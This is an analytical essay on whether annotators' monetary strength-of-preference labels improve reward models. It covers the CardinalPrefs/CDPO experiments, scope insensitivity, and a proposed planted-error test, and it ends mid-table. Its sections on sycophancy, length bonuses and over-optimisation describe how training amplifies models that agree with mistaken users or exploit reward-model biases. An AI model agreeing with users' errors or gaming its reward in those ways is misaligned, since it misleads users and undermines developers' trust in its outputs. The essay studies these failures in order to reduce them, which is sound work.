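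*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that differences between annotators cause problems even with one prompt and two responses. If no annotator cares which response they get, A wins half the time. A also wins about half the time if a fifth of annotators value A 10 units above B and nearly always choose it, while the rest prefer B by 0.5 units and choose A about 38% of the time. In this second case, however, A is better by an average of 1.6 units.

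Whitfill and Slocum also offer less convincing evidence from their own data. They say the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the sums people name should follow a logistic distribution, and they find that the real sums are more tightly bunched. However, the formula describes how noisy people's choices are between two particular responses. How much the sums vary from pair to pair depends on which pairs the researchers collected, so a different distribution doesn't contradict the formula.

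### CardinalPrefs and CDPO

The dataset, CardinalPrefs, covers more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, earned about $15 an hour. For each pair, they ranked the two responses and entered the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one. The instructions explained that at any higher price they would rather keep the money and accept the worse response. The annotators reported that naming a sum made each pair take roughly 6–10% longer.

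Whitfill and Slocum also tried giving a reference improvement a value of 1 and asking annotators to value other improvements relative to it. Their dataset includes both these labels and the ones in money. A shared reference could stop annotators from each choosing their own starting point, as jurors did when setting punitive damages. Whitfill and Slocum don't report separate results for the two formats, so readers can't tell which worked better.

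Only one annotator labeled each training pair. On a small separate set, the annotators' "congruence" was about 67%, but Whitfill and Slocum don't define the term. If it means how often two annotators preferred the same response, 67% isn't far above the 50% expected by chance, and it doesn't show whether they named similar sums.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's figures by their standard deviation and then train on the squared error. If w is the label and D is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other one, the loss is

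(D − w)²

The push on the score difference D is 2(w − D), which is zero only when D equals the label w. Accurate labels of 1 and 30 therefore produce score differences of 1 and 30, a ratio that the margin loss would shrink. If the labels are compressed to 1 and 3, the score differences will be 1 and 3 too. When similar pairs have different labels, the loss is lowest at their average, which a few very large sums can change a lot.

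Cardinal direct preference optimization, or CDPO, applies the same loss without a separate reward model, taking the scores from the policy as DPO does.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that if annotators give a sum for every possible pair of responses, training a reward model on these sums with squared error and then maximising the average reward always finds the developer's preferred model. The proof assumes that each sum equals the real difference in value, that is, that f(d) = kd. Scope insensitivity is a reason to doubt this assumption.

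The proof is also about the developer's preferences, but the sums come from annotators. An annotator without diabetes might truthfully say they would pay very little for better advice about insulin. The instructions ask what the annotator would spend, so they don't clearly tell annotators to consider how much the improvement matters to the person who wrote the prompt.

### Choosing between two models

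The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment by Whitfill and Slocum, who used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts so that annotators could judge whole models. Annotators chose the better response to each prompt, put a monetary value on each choice, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each mixed the two models based on the answers, and a method succeeded if it gave more weight to the model the annotator preferred overall.

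CDPO succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods favoured different models in just 48 cases, where CDPO succeeded 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. The last two percentages add up to more than 100% because both methods got credit when an annotator liked the two models equally. That implies 12 ties. In the other 36 cases, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO four times.

The sums evidently contained information about overall preferences that the choices lacked. But with three prompts, they matter mainly when one large improvement has to outweigh two small ones. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a medical correction is worth 100 and two other improvements are worth 0.2 each. The sums give the right answer as long as an annotator values the correction at more than twice as much as each small improvement. A scope elasticity of 0.12 is enough for that, which is about as weak as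 the response to oil spills in the Norwegian survey. But with that elasticity, the annotator's values for 100 of the small improvements would add up to nearly 50 times the value for the medical correction, when they are really worth a fifth as much.

The experiment also resembles an internal scope test, because the same person gives the dollar amounts and judges the models. Someone who has entered $6 for one prompt and $1 for each of the other two will find it awkward to prefer the model that won the two $1 prompts. Asking one group for the amounts and another for the overall preferences would remove this pressure to be consistent.

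Whitfill and Slocum tried several versions of the experiment in a pilot and expanded the one that gave promising results. If the 401 cases include the pilot data, CDPO's advantage is probably somewhat overstated. Their standard errors also treat the 401 cases as independent, although the cases came from only a few people.

### Training on simulated and real labels

The second experiment trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on preferences simulated by a reward model, which scored both responses in each pair. CDPO used the exact difference between the scores, while DPO used only which score was higher. The same reward model then scored the results, and CDPO improved the average score by about 50% more than DPO. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large score differences.

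These labels are proportional to the supposed quality gap by construction, so the experiment shows what perfect cardinal labels could achieve, but not what human labels would. Whitfill and Slocum infer that CDPO would still beat DPO with a tenth as much data, because it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Those figures support about a seventh, and only for perfect labels. They could easily have tested how much of the advantage remains when large differences are compressed by training on the square root of each difference.

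The third experiment used the same training procedure with the human labels from CardinalPrefs. Most rows in the table show how often each trained model's scores favoured the response the annotator preferred. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each improvement was and whether it concerned substance or style. The last row comes from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat those of OpenAI's GPT-4.

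| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated sum | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO gives up minor stylistic improvements to get the important cases right. The results fit that conclusion, and the importance ratings are useful because they don't come from the annotators who named the sums. But both methods score close to the 50% expected by chance, and on substance both score below it. Whitfill and Slocum don't report sample sizes or margins of error for this table. The style percentages could come from as few as nine cases, with six successes for DPO and five for CDPO.

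The results also depend heavily on β, the setting that controls how far the policy moves from its starting point. The table uses β = 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response in 65.0% of comparisons and DPO in 50.0%. Weighting the comparisons by stated sum widened the gap to 75.6% against 47.2%. At 0.25, both methods scored 34.0%, far worse than chance. Whitfill and Slocum call the results robust because CDPO matched or beat DPO at every setting, and they didn't choose the setting where it did best. Still, a score that varies from 34% to 65% depending on one setting is hard to interpret without repeated training runs.

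The Arena-Hard result doesn't depend on the annotators' monetary valuations. CDPO beat GPT-4 about 55% more often than DPO did, but still on only about 6% of attempts. A win rate also counts every win equally, so a higher one doesn't show that a model prioritizes the important prompts. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, CDPO and DPO scored within half a percentage point of each other.

### The objections from contingent valuation

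The annotators never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which compared hypothetical and actual payments in 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35, which supports the defence, but the mean was 2.60 and the highest was 25. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later analysis of 87 studies, found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about two.

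If people overstated every sum by a factor of two, dividing by a standard deviation would remove the error. But Murphy and colleagues found that the overstatement grows with the sum. Their model predicts that someone who says $10 would pay about $10, while someone who says $32.50 would pay about $16. The second stated sum is 3.25 times the first, but the actual payment would be only about 1.6 times as large. This overstatement stretches the differences between sums, whereas scope insensitivity compresses them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. The pattern comes from comparing different goods in different studies, so it may not hold for one person valuing many responses. If the example labels from CardinalPrefs, 0.13 and 6.34, are typical, most of the sums are also small enough for the overstatement to be slight.

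Scope is the more serious problem. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a scope test, such as planting one error in some responses and ten in others and checking how much the sums rise. The two examples show a little sensitivity to scope. The label of 6.34 was for a proper explanation of data structures instead of the spreadsheet error message "#NAME?", and the label of 0.13 was for a more formal and informative account of the nuclear family. The first label is nearly 50 times the second, but nobody measured how many times larger the first improvement really was.

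Dividing by a standard deviation can't correct compression. Suppose an annotator names $1 for a gap of 1 and $10 for a gap of 100. Whatever number a developer divides by, the second label is still 10 times the first when it should be 100 times. Whitfill and Slocum take the single peak and few extreme values in the rescaled sums as a sign that pooling the annotators caused no serious problems. But one would also expect few extreme values if annotators understated the largest gaps.

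In their remaining check, Whitfill and Slocum predicted the sums for pairs they had kept out of training. CDPO's squared error was 56% smaller than DPO's, so the sums are at least partly predictable. But CDPO was trained on this kind of label and DPO wasn't. If annotators had named about $5 for every improvement, CDPO would have learned to predict $5 and done very well. The check therefore can't distinguish sums that rise with the importance of the improvement from sums that are wrong in a consistent way.

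### Whether the method only has to beat ordinal data

A defender of the method can reply that even inaccurate sums are better than no record of how strong a preference is. Compressed sums still give a medical correction more weight than a spelling correction. Zhao and colleagues' theory offers some support, since it implies that a small amount of cardinal data can prevent the worst losses. They suggest that annotators could flag especially poor responses, but warn that any such data "must be an effective proxy for true utility".

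The reply works if the errors in the sums are mostly compression. It works less well if the sums vary for reasons unrelated to importance, such as the annotator's previous figure or how large a sum they find natural. Training then weights comparisons more or less at random, which can be worse than weighting them equally. *ResponseRank* found something like this with response times, because using them produced much worse reward models than the plain loss did. The experiment with three prompts is good evidence that the sums help more than they hurt when an annotator compares a few prompts together, but the evidence from full training runs is much weaker.

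Ordinal data is also a weak baseline. Many annotators already choose between "slightly better" and "much better", and Whitfill and Slocum never compare sums of money with these grades, which might provide most of the benefit with less noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats grades as ordered categories, without assuming that "much better" is worth three times "slightly better". Its models predicted the grade to within one step about 85% of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe another alternative that needs no numbers from annotators. Under certain assumptions, collecting two comparisons from each person instead of one is enough to work out how preferences vary across a population.

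Nobody seems to have published a replication of, or direct reply to, the CardinalPrefs experiments as of late 2026. Ghafouri and colleagues make a general criticism that applies to the sums of money, citing experiments where people chose one option but put a higher number on the one they had rejected. The most similar later use of money is in PRISM-X, where Kirk and colleagues asked for subscription prices using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. A person names a maximum price, a random draw sets the actual price, and the person buys only if the actual price is no higher than the maximum. People do best by naming the most they would really pay, because a higher figure risks paying too much and a lower one risks missing a bargain. But the purchases in PRISM-X were hypothetical too, which removed this incentive, and participants priced whole models rather than individual improvements.

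## How distorted strength carries into the trained model

Distorted strengths matter because they can affect the trained policy. Some errors in the labels disappear during training, some carry over at about their original size, and some grow.

The policy gains from high scores and pays a penalty for leaving its starting model. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and π(y|x) for the trained policy's probability. At the best compromise, r(x,y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) has the same value for every response. If it didn't, the policy could do better by moving some probability to the responses where the value is higher. Solving for π gives

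π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y) / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must still add up to 1. Real training algorithms only approximate this policy, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). For two responses A and B, the formula means that training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

### Compression on a single prompt

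Suppose the reward model's score difference between two responses equals the stated strength of preference, s = d^E, where d is the quality gap and E is the scope elasticity. As long as E is above zero, the better response still gets the higher score, but compression changes how far the policy moves towards it.

The table shows how often the policy gives the better of two responses when the starting model gives each of them half the time. The compressed labels have an elasticity of 0.2.

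| Quality gap | Compressed label | Accurate labels, β = 1 | Compressed labels, β = 1 | Compressed labels, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 52% | 65% | 78% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| 10 | 1.58 | 99.995% | 83% | 96% |

When the gap is 10, a policy trained on accurate labels gives the worse response about once in 22,000 attempts, while one trained on compressed labels with the same β gives it about once in six.

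A developer who notices that the policy has moved too little can lower β, but this makes the policy move further on every prompt. Suppose half the prompts have a gap of 10 and half have a gap of 0.1. Compressed labels with β = 0.5 then move the policy about as far from its starting model, in total, as accurate labels with β = 1. But much of that movement is now on the prompts where the choice hardly matters, and the policy gives the worse response to the important prompts once in 25 attempts. It still achieves about 92% of the improvement in average quality that accurate labels would bring, so the harm is mostly in the rare serious failures.

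Compression does more damage when the starting model usually gives the worse response. If it gives the worse response 1,000 times as often as the better one, accurate labels for a gap of 10 raise the better response's share to 96%. Compressed labels raise it to only about 0.5%, even though the reward model scores the better response higher.

### Trade-offs between prompts

A policy often can't improve on every prompt at once, because one habit, such as giving short answers, affects many prompts. Suppose a change brings n small gains of size a but gives up one large gain of size b. Developers should want it only if na is greater than b. Training on stated strengths favours it whenever n × a^E is greater than b^E, which is the same as

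E < ln(n) / ln(b/a)

In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the medical correction is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2, so b/a is 500. Two small improvements outweigh the correction if the elasticity is below 0.11, and four outweigh it if the elasticity is below 0.22. An elasticity of 0.2 therefore gives the right answer with two small improvements but the wrong one with four.

The next table uses elasticities from the environmental surveys, so it shows only what would happen if annotators responded to quality gaps as weakly as the survey respondents did to physical amounts.

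| Scope elasticity | Small gains needed to outweigh the medical correction |
|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 501 |
| 0.44 (wilderness areas) | 16 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.12 (Norwegian coast) | 3 |
| 0.02 (Atlanta birds) | 2 |
| 0 | 2 |

If the elasticity is zero, every improvement gets the same label, so adding up the labels only counts wins. The cardinal feedback that the developer paid for is then no more informative than ordinal feedback, and the limits that Whitfill and Slocum proved for ordinal feedback apply to it.

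Serious cases are usually rare, which makes the requirement stricter. Suppose a habit slightly improves the answers to 199 prompts, by 0.2 each, and ruins the answer to one medical prompt, a loss of 100. The gains add up to about 40, so the habit does more harm than good. But the stated strengths add up to a net loss only if the elasticity is above 0.85. At an elasticity of 0.2, the small gains add up to about 144 and the medical loss counts for 2.5.

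The same arithmetic applies to risk. *ResponseRank* gives the example of choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. If the results are certain, knowing which is better is enough to choose the best action. If they are uncertain, the choice also depends on how much better one result is than another.

Compression can change which response scores higher on a single prompt if the reward model has to average over outcomes it can't predict. Suppose a bold medical answer is better than a cautious one by 10 in 95% of cases and worse by 1,000 in the other 5%, and the reward model can't tell these cases apart. On average, the bold answer is worse by 40.5. But with an elasticity of 0.2, the labels favour it by an average of 1.3. The elasticity would have to be at least 0.64 for the labels to favour the cautious answer.

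### Errors that average out, pass through or grow

Random errors tend to average out when a reward model generalises from many similar comparisons, but less so when comparisons are scarce.

Errors that depend only on the quality gap carry over to the policy. If every annotator doubles every label, this has the same effect as halving β. If annotators compress gaps of 1 and 100 into labels of 1 and 2.5, the policy's log-odds also shift in the ratio of 1 to 2.5. This ratio won't improve with more annotators or worsen with more training.

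An error can grow when the labels follow some feature that the policy can easily produce more of. Let u be the true value of a response, z the amount of the feature, and c a small bonus that annotators give for each unit of it:

r(x,y) = u(x,y) + c × z(x,y)

Putting this reward into the policy formula gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(u(x,y) / β) exp(c × z(x,y) / β)

Each additional unit of the feature therefore multiplies a response's odds by exp(c/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and annotators also add 0.1 for every extra 100 words, an error that would be hard to notice in any one label. If two responses are otherwise equally good, an extra 100 words multiplies the longer one's odds by 2.7, and an extra 500 words multiplies them by 148.

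Shapira and colleagues derive a general condition for such growth. When training is light, the change in the average amount of the feature is approximately the covariance between the feature and the reward, divided by β. The covariance is over the starting model's own responses. With the bonus included, this becomes

change in average z ≈ [Cov(z, u) + c × Var(z)] / β

The bonus raises the feature only if the starting model's responses already vary in it, since otherwise both terms are zero. Quality also mustn't fall fast enough to cancel the bonus as the feature increases. If response lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 words and are unrelated to quality, the formula is exact, and the bonus for length adds 100 words to the average response at β = 0.1 and 200 words at β = 0.05.

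Compression doesn't itself favour features such as a confident tone, but it makes a bonus for one more likely to outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose annotators give a confident tone a bonus of 2, and a correct but hesitant answer is better than a confident wrong one by 10. If they report the 10 accurately, the correct answer still comes out ahead by 8. If they compress it to 1.58, the wrong answer comes out ahead by 0.42.

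Stated strength can also introduce a bias that annotators' choices don't contain. Suppose annotators always choose a correct answer over a wrong one, and state a strength of 3 when the correct answer is confident and 2 when it is hesitant. Their choices show no preference for confidence, but a reward model trained to match the strengths will score the confident correct answer one point above the hesitant one. At β = 0.5, that point multiplies the ratio of the confident answer's probability to the hesitant one's by 7.4, compared with the starting model. This follows from the mathematics of training, but nobody seems to have checked whether annotators state higher strengths when the correct answer is confident.

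### Length and over-optimisation

Whitfill and Slocum write that preference-based measures often reward superficial tricks such as longer replies, polished style and sycophancy. They cite work by Singhal and colleagues, *A Long Way to Go* (2023). *A Long Way to Go* found that much of the gain in reward from RLHF came from longer responses, and that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. The study's reward models learned only from which response people chose, so the finding doesn't cover how strongly people preferred it.

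Training a policy against a reward model can also go wrong when the reward model has no single obvious bias. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, the score from that model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. This effect, called over-optimisation, also arose from data that recorded only which response won.

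Random errors are enough to cause some over-optimisation, even if they average out across the training data. Suppose a developer generates several equally good responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen response will be overrated by 1.5 on average with 10 responses, and by 2.5 with 100. Training a policy to get high scores favours overrated responses in much the same way. Noisier strength labels would make the reward model's errors larger wherever it has few similar comparisons to learn from.

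### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For example, a user might ask whether muscle can turn into fat and say they think it can. A sycophantic model would agree instead of explaining that muscle can't turn into fat.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage this. They took prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer, mostly based on general-knowledge questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses from a model told to support the user and 64 from a model told to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

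They also generated varying numbers of responses from a separate model and kept the highest-scoring one each time. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The separate model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

So optimisation increased whatever earned a higher reward, which on a large minority of prompts was agreement. The exact share is uncertain because the two sets of responses came from different instructions. Shapira and colleagues also didn't control for length or emotional tone, so the reward models may have scored responses higher for an encouraging style. Not every agreeing response was wrong, since some of the prompt templates have the user suggest the correct answer, and one example asks for the model's favourite colour. The reward models had at most seven billion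 parameters, and developers often use much larger ones.

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to annotators' choices, citing Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias may be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt, but they haven't tested this. All of this evidence is about which response people prefer. Nobody seems to have measured whether annotators also state stronger preferences for responses that agree with the user.

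The theory shows why strength would matter. Suppose 80% of responses that agree with a user's mistake beat a correction 70% of the time, and the other 20%, which are dangerous, beat it only 2% of the time. Annotators would then choose agreement in 56% of comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry formula would give agreement a slightly lower average score than correction, because the dangerous responses lose so heavily. A reward model that underestimated how heavily they lose could favour agreement.

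Shapira and colleagues also show that a few excellent responses can reverse the effect of training. In a simple version of their example, the starting model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and every agreeing response scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, and the rest, which are excellent, score 5. The average correction scores 0.5, so light training (β = 5) raises agreement slightly, to 51%. Stronger training (β = 1) lowers it to 15%, because it shifts the model toward the excellent corrections. But if an elasticity of 0.2 compresses the score of 5 to 1.38, the stronger training raises agreement to 68%.

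### Familiar text and lost diversity

Ask some chatbots for a joke about coffee five times, and they will tell the one about the coffee that got mugged every time. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for this loss of variety, which often follows preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators help cause it because they favour familiar, predictable text. They model this typicality bias as a bonus proportional to the logarithm of the starting model's own probability for the response:

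r(x,y) = u(x,y) + α ln π_ref(y|x)

In the policy formula, the bonus changes the exponent on the starting model:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(x,y) / β)

If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, and responses that were already common become more common. Among equally good responses, the policy favors the more familiar one. Suppose the starting model tells one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time. The policy tells the first joke 69% of the time with an exponent of 2, and 94% of the time with an exponent of 6.7.

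*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which annotators rated responses individually. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The response that was more predictable to a language model was more likely to have the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two language models. Going from one standard deviation below the average difference in predictability to one above it raised a response's chance of having the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

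This is good evidence that annotators favour predictable text, but it is less clear that the preference is a bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The analysis also used only which response had the higher helpfulness rating, so it covers the direction of the preference but not its strength. HelpSteer's ratings could be used to test whether predictability widens the gap between two responses' ratings, but the analysis doesn't report this.

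The estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole response. With β = 0.1, putting 0.57 into the formula directly gives the exponent of 6.7 in the example. For responses of 100 tokens, converting the estimate to the right units gives an exponent of about 1.06, and the policy would produce the more common joke 61% of the time instead of 60%. The effect would be larger for very short responses. On this calculation, typicality bias alone probably can't explain a severe loss of variety in longer texts.

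*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the diversity score of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, fell from 22.5% before post-training to 5.3% after DPO. This drop also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Asking the trained model for several responses with their probabilities raised the score to about 15%, so the model could still produce more variety than it usually did.

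Other evidence on which stage reduces diversity is mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, who found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The paper also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in one model's post-training data. A model could learn to repeat such a story without any annotator preferring it.

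*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two versions of a model that went through the same three stages of training. The Think version lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and the Instruct version during DPO. On three maths and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased the Think version's diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied responses than the data they are supposed to match. It also notes that a reward model can estimate annotators' preferences perfectly and still preserve typicality bias, so collecting more comparisons won't remove it.

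Training on perfectly accurate labels can still reduce variety. If one joke is better than another by 0.5 and the starting model tells them equally often, a policy trained with β = 0.1 will tell the better joke 99.3% of the time. Annotators who see one pair at a time can't record that a repeated joke gets tiresome, because the repetition isn't in either response.

### What limits the damage

Developers can limit amplification by raising β or training for fewer steps, but they also lose some real improvement. Amplification also depends on how often the starting model agrees with mistakes. If agreement has a bonus of 0.5 and β is 0.25, training raises a 30% rate of agreeing with a mistake to 76%, but a 0.1% rate to only 0.7%. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect little amplification when the starting model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes.

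Developers can also combine the reward model with other training signals. For example, a policy penalised for padding will stop lengthening its responses once the penalty for more words outweighs the reward model's bonus for them. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, and calculate the smallest one that stops sycophancy from rising. They didn't test it, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. The penalty requires software to recognise agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit that software's mistakes too.

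Many tasks don't need annotators to judge quality. A program can run code against tests or check a mathematical proof, and a response's confident tone doesn't affect the result. When the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, annotators can't distort it.

Pass-or-fail scores still don't record how much each task matters. A bug that endangers patients and a bug that misplaces a button both count as one failure unless the developer gives them different weights. If a developer adds a reward model's score to the test result, the reward model's biases can still determine which of two passing programs scores higher. Checkable rewards don't necessarily restore lost diversity either. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Instruct version's diversity kept falling during the final training stage, which used checkable rewards.

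## How to test and correct annotators' strength ratings

A developer can measure its annotators' sensitivity to scope directly by running a scope test on them, with planted errors in place of the birds or acres used in environmental surveys. Research on those surveys can't show how sensitive a particular team is. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016) considers it largely established that surveys can show a response to scope. But *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) cites the BP-funded review by Burrows and colleagues, in which 27 of 59 studies of passive-use value failed an external scope test.

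### A planted-error test

1. Take good responses and make damaged copies with one, three or nine errors. Experts should check that the errors are about equally serious. The nine errors should include the three, and the three should include the one, so that the copies differ only in how many errors they contain.
2. Assign each annotator at random to one of the three levels. The annotator compares a clean response with a damaged copy from that level, in a batch of ordinary pairs that is otherwise the same for everyone.
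3. Ask how much better the clean response is, using a format with enough room. With three grades coded 1 to 3, the elasticity across a ninefold range can't exceed 0.5.
4. After the annotator has answered, ask them to mark every error they noticed.
5. Estimate the scope elasticity and its 95% interval.

The shared batch matters because annotators tend to spread their grades over whatever they see. Someone who saw only one-error copies and someone who saw only nine-error copies might both grade them around the middle of the scale. The researcher would then mistake an effect of the batch for insensitivity.

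The marks in step 4 show whether annotators failed to notice errors or noticed them but failed to weigh them. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, translation raters who reviewed their own work benefited mainly by finding errors they had missed. If annotators notice 90% of single errors but only half the errors in a nine-error copy, they see 0.9 and 4.5 errors on average, so even ratings proportional to what they saw would have an elasticity of only 0.73. Annotators mark errors last because marking them earlier would turn the task into counting. If a language model checks the planted errors, the researcher shouldn't tell it how many to expect, since models' counts shifted towards a suggested number in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*.

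The elasticity is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of stated strength against the logarithm of the number of errors. One, three and nine are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so if the groups are the same size, the slope depends only on the one-error and nine-error groups. The three-error group shows whether strength keeps rising or levels off after a few errors. Zero has no logarithm, and answers of zero can be common (26% of the answers in Chung's survey). If many answers are zero, the researcher can use the logarithm of each group's average instead.

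### How many annotators the test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is about

n = 15.7 / δ²

where δ is the difference between the averages in standard deviations. The table converts δ into an elasticity, assuming that the logarithms of the answers have a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of people would then be within a factor of 2.7 of the typical answer.

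| Difference between the one-error and nine-error groups | Annotators in each group | Elasticity | Margin of error for the elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 63 | 0.23 | ±0.16 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | about 390 | 0.09 | ±0.06 |

With 390 people in each group, the test will usually detect an elasticity of 0.09, at which the strength rating for nine errors is only 22% higher than for one. A significant result is therefore far from enough to show that ratings adequately reflect the number of errors, so the researcher should also report the elasticity.

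Three groups of 390 is a lot of annotators, though far fewer than the 6,400 who worked on HelpSteer3. The researcher can reduce the number needed by subtracting each person's average answer on the shared pairs. If personal habits account for half the variation in the answers, this roughly halves the number. The five annotators behind CardinalPrefs would still be far too few for an external test.

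### An internal version and an adding-up check

In the internal version, each annotator sees all three levels, on unrelated prompts scattered through a batch. This version needs fewer people because it compares each annotator's ratings with their own ratings at other levels. If the internal elasticity is 0.6 and the external one is 0.1, annotators can respond to size when they have other pairs for comparison, but the strength they state for any one pair depends heavily on which others they saw.

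An adding-up check uses four versions of one response, with nine, six, three and no errors. One group of annotators compares the version with nine errors to the one with none. Three other groups judge one step each, from nine errors to six, from six to three, and from three to none. The strength ratings for the three steps should add up to the rating for the full comparison. If ratings have an elasticity of 0.2 with respect to the difference in errors, the three would add up to 2.4 times that rating.

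This check is easier with AI responses than with rivers because annotators can see the partly corrected response on the screen, whereas people valuing a river have to imagine having already paid for part of its clean-up. The errors don't need to be equally serious, since any decline in value from step to step counts in both totals. But the check can't detect a mistake that affects every step equally, such as giving too little weight to medical harm. It also doesn't work well with three grades coded 1 to 3, because the ratings for the steps can never add up to less than 3 and the rating for the whole can never exceed 3.

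### Setting the expected response in advance

An elasticity below 1 doesn't prove insensitivity, because the number of errors is only a stand-in for their importance. The radiologists who checked planted errors in CT reports considered only 29% of the errors they logged to be significant. Errors can also interact. After three wrong figures, a reader may stop trusting a financial summary altogether, so six more would make little difference. Other errors might be harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

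Experts can deal with this by estimating how much worse the nine-error copy is before anyone sees the annotators' answers. If they conclude that it is five to nine times as bad as the one-error copy, the elasticity should be between 0.73 and 1. A result of 0.20 ± 0.06 would then be a clear failure, while 0.70 ± 0.16 would be inconclusive. Fixing the range in advance would avoid the kind of argument economists had over the bird and wilderness data, where each side defended its own analysis after the results were known.

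Experts can be insensitive to scope too, and if they grade importance from 1 to 10, they may compress large differences just as annotators do. They should instead estimate something countable, such as how many of 1,000 readers would take a wrong dose or how many hours a programmer would lose to a bug. Such estimates are much harder to make for a limerick, so the test will be most convincing where mistakes have measurable consequences.

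### Consistency without sensitivity

A correction restores information if the corrected strength ratings follow the quality gaps more closely on new pairs. Making an annotator's ratings consistent with one another is easier, but it can leave them as insensitive to the size of those gaps as before. A developer can check whether the correction worked by repeating the external test with new pairs and new groups of annotators.

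When different people are asked what they would donate to one child or to 20 children, the two groups name virtually the same sum, but people asked about both adjust their answers (Simmons, 2013, *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*). *Unit Asking* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) found that people gave more to a group of needy people if they had first said what they would give to one of them. A replication by Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues, also called *Unit Asking*, found that this method raised donations for children, animals and the environment.

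But people may give more after this question without responding to the size of the group. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) reports four donation studies, with 2,045 people in total, that tested this. Unit asking raised donations, but people gave no more to larger groups. Asking about a series of steadily larger groups raised donations further in three of the four studies, but still didn't make people sensitive to the size of the final group. A fifth study, with 537 people, used a contingent valuation design and found scope sensitivity whichever way the researchers asked. The type of valuation may therefore have mattered more than the sequence of questions.

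Asking annotators to value one corrected error first might raise the strength they state for correcting nine, but it could raise the strength for correcting three by just as much. Rescaling each person's answers or dropping inconsistent annotators can reduce noise without adding information about the size of the improvement.

### Making the difference easier to see

Annotators may respond weakly because they can't picture what is at stake. Chung tested a version of this idea with 246 people, most of them students, at the London School of Economics. Half watched a nine-minute video about the Amazon rainforest on a tablet. The rest explored the same material with a virtual-reality headset, in a room at 32°C with the smell of rain on soil. Both presentations ended with a satellite view of two conservation programmes, one covering 20% of the forest and the other 50%.

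| Presentation | Mean payment for 20% | Mean payment for 50% | Scope elasticity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
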